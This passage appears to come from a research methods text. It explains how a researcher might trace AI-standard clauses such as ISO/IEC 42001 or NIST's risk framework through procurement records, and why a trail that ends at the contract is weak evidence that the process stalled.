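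A tender that cites ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, or NIST's risk management framework would make a more typical case than Anthropic's. The researcher could follow the clause from the request for proposals to the winning bid, the acceptance record and the renewal. An outside auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer might keep a copy of the certificate and note when it expires. NIST's framework is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it, so a supplier can only describe how it follows the framework, and an official has to decide whether the description is good enough.

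A trail that ends at the contract is weak evidence of a stall. The official might have checked the certificate on the supplier's website without saving a copy, or a reseller might hold the file. The buyer could also have published the contract without the annex that contains the safety terms. Before coding the case as a stall, the researcher should ask the contract manager what the supplier sent and whether anyone opened it.
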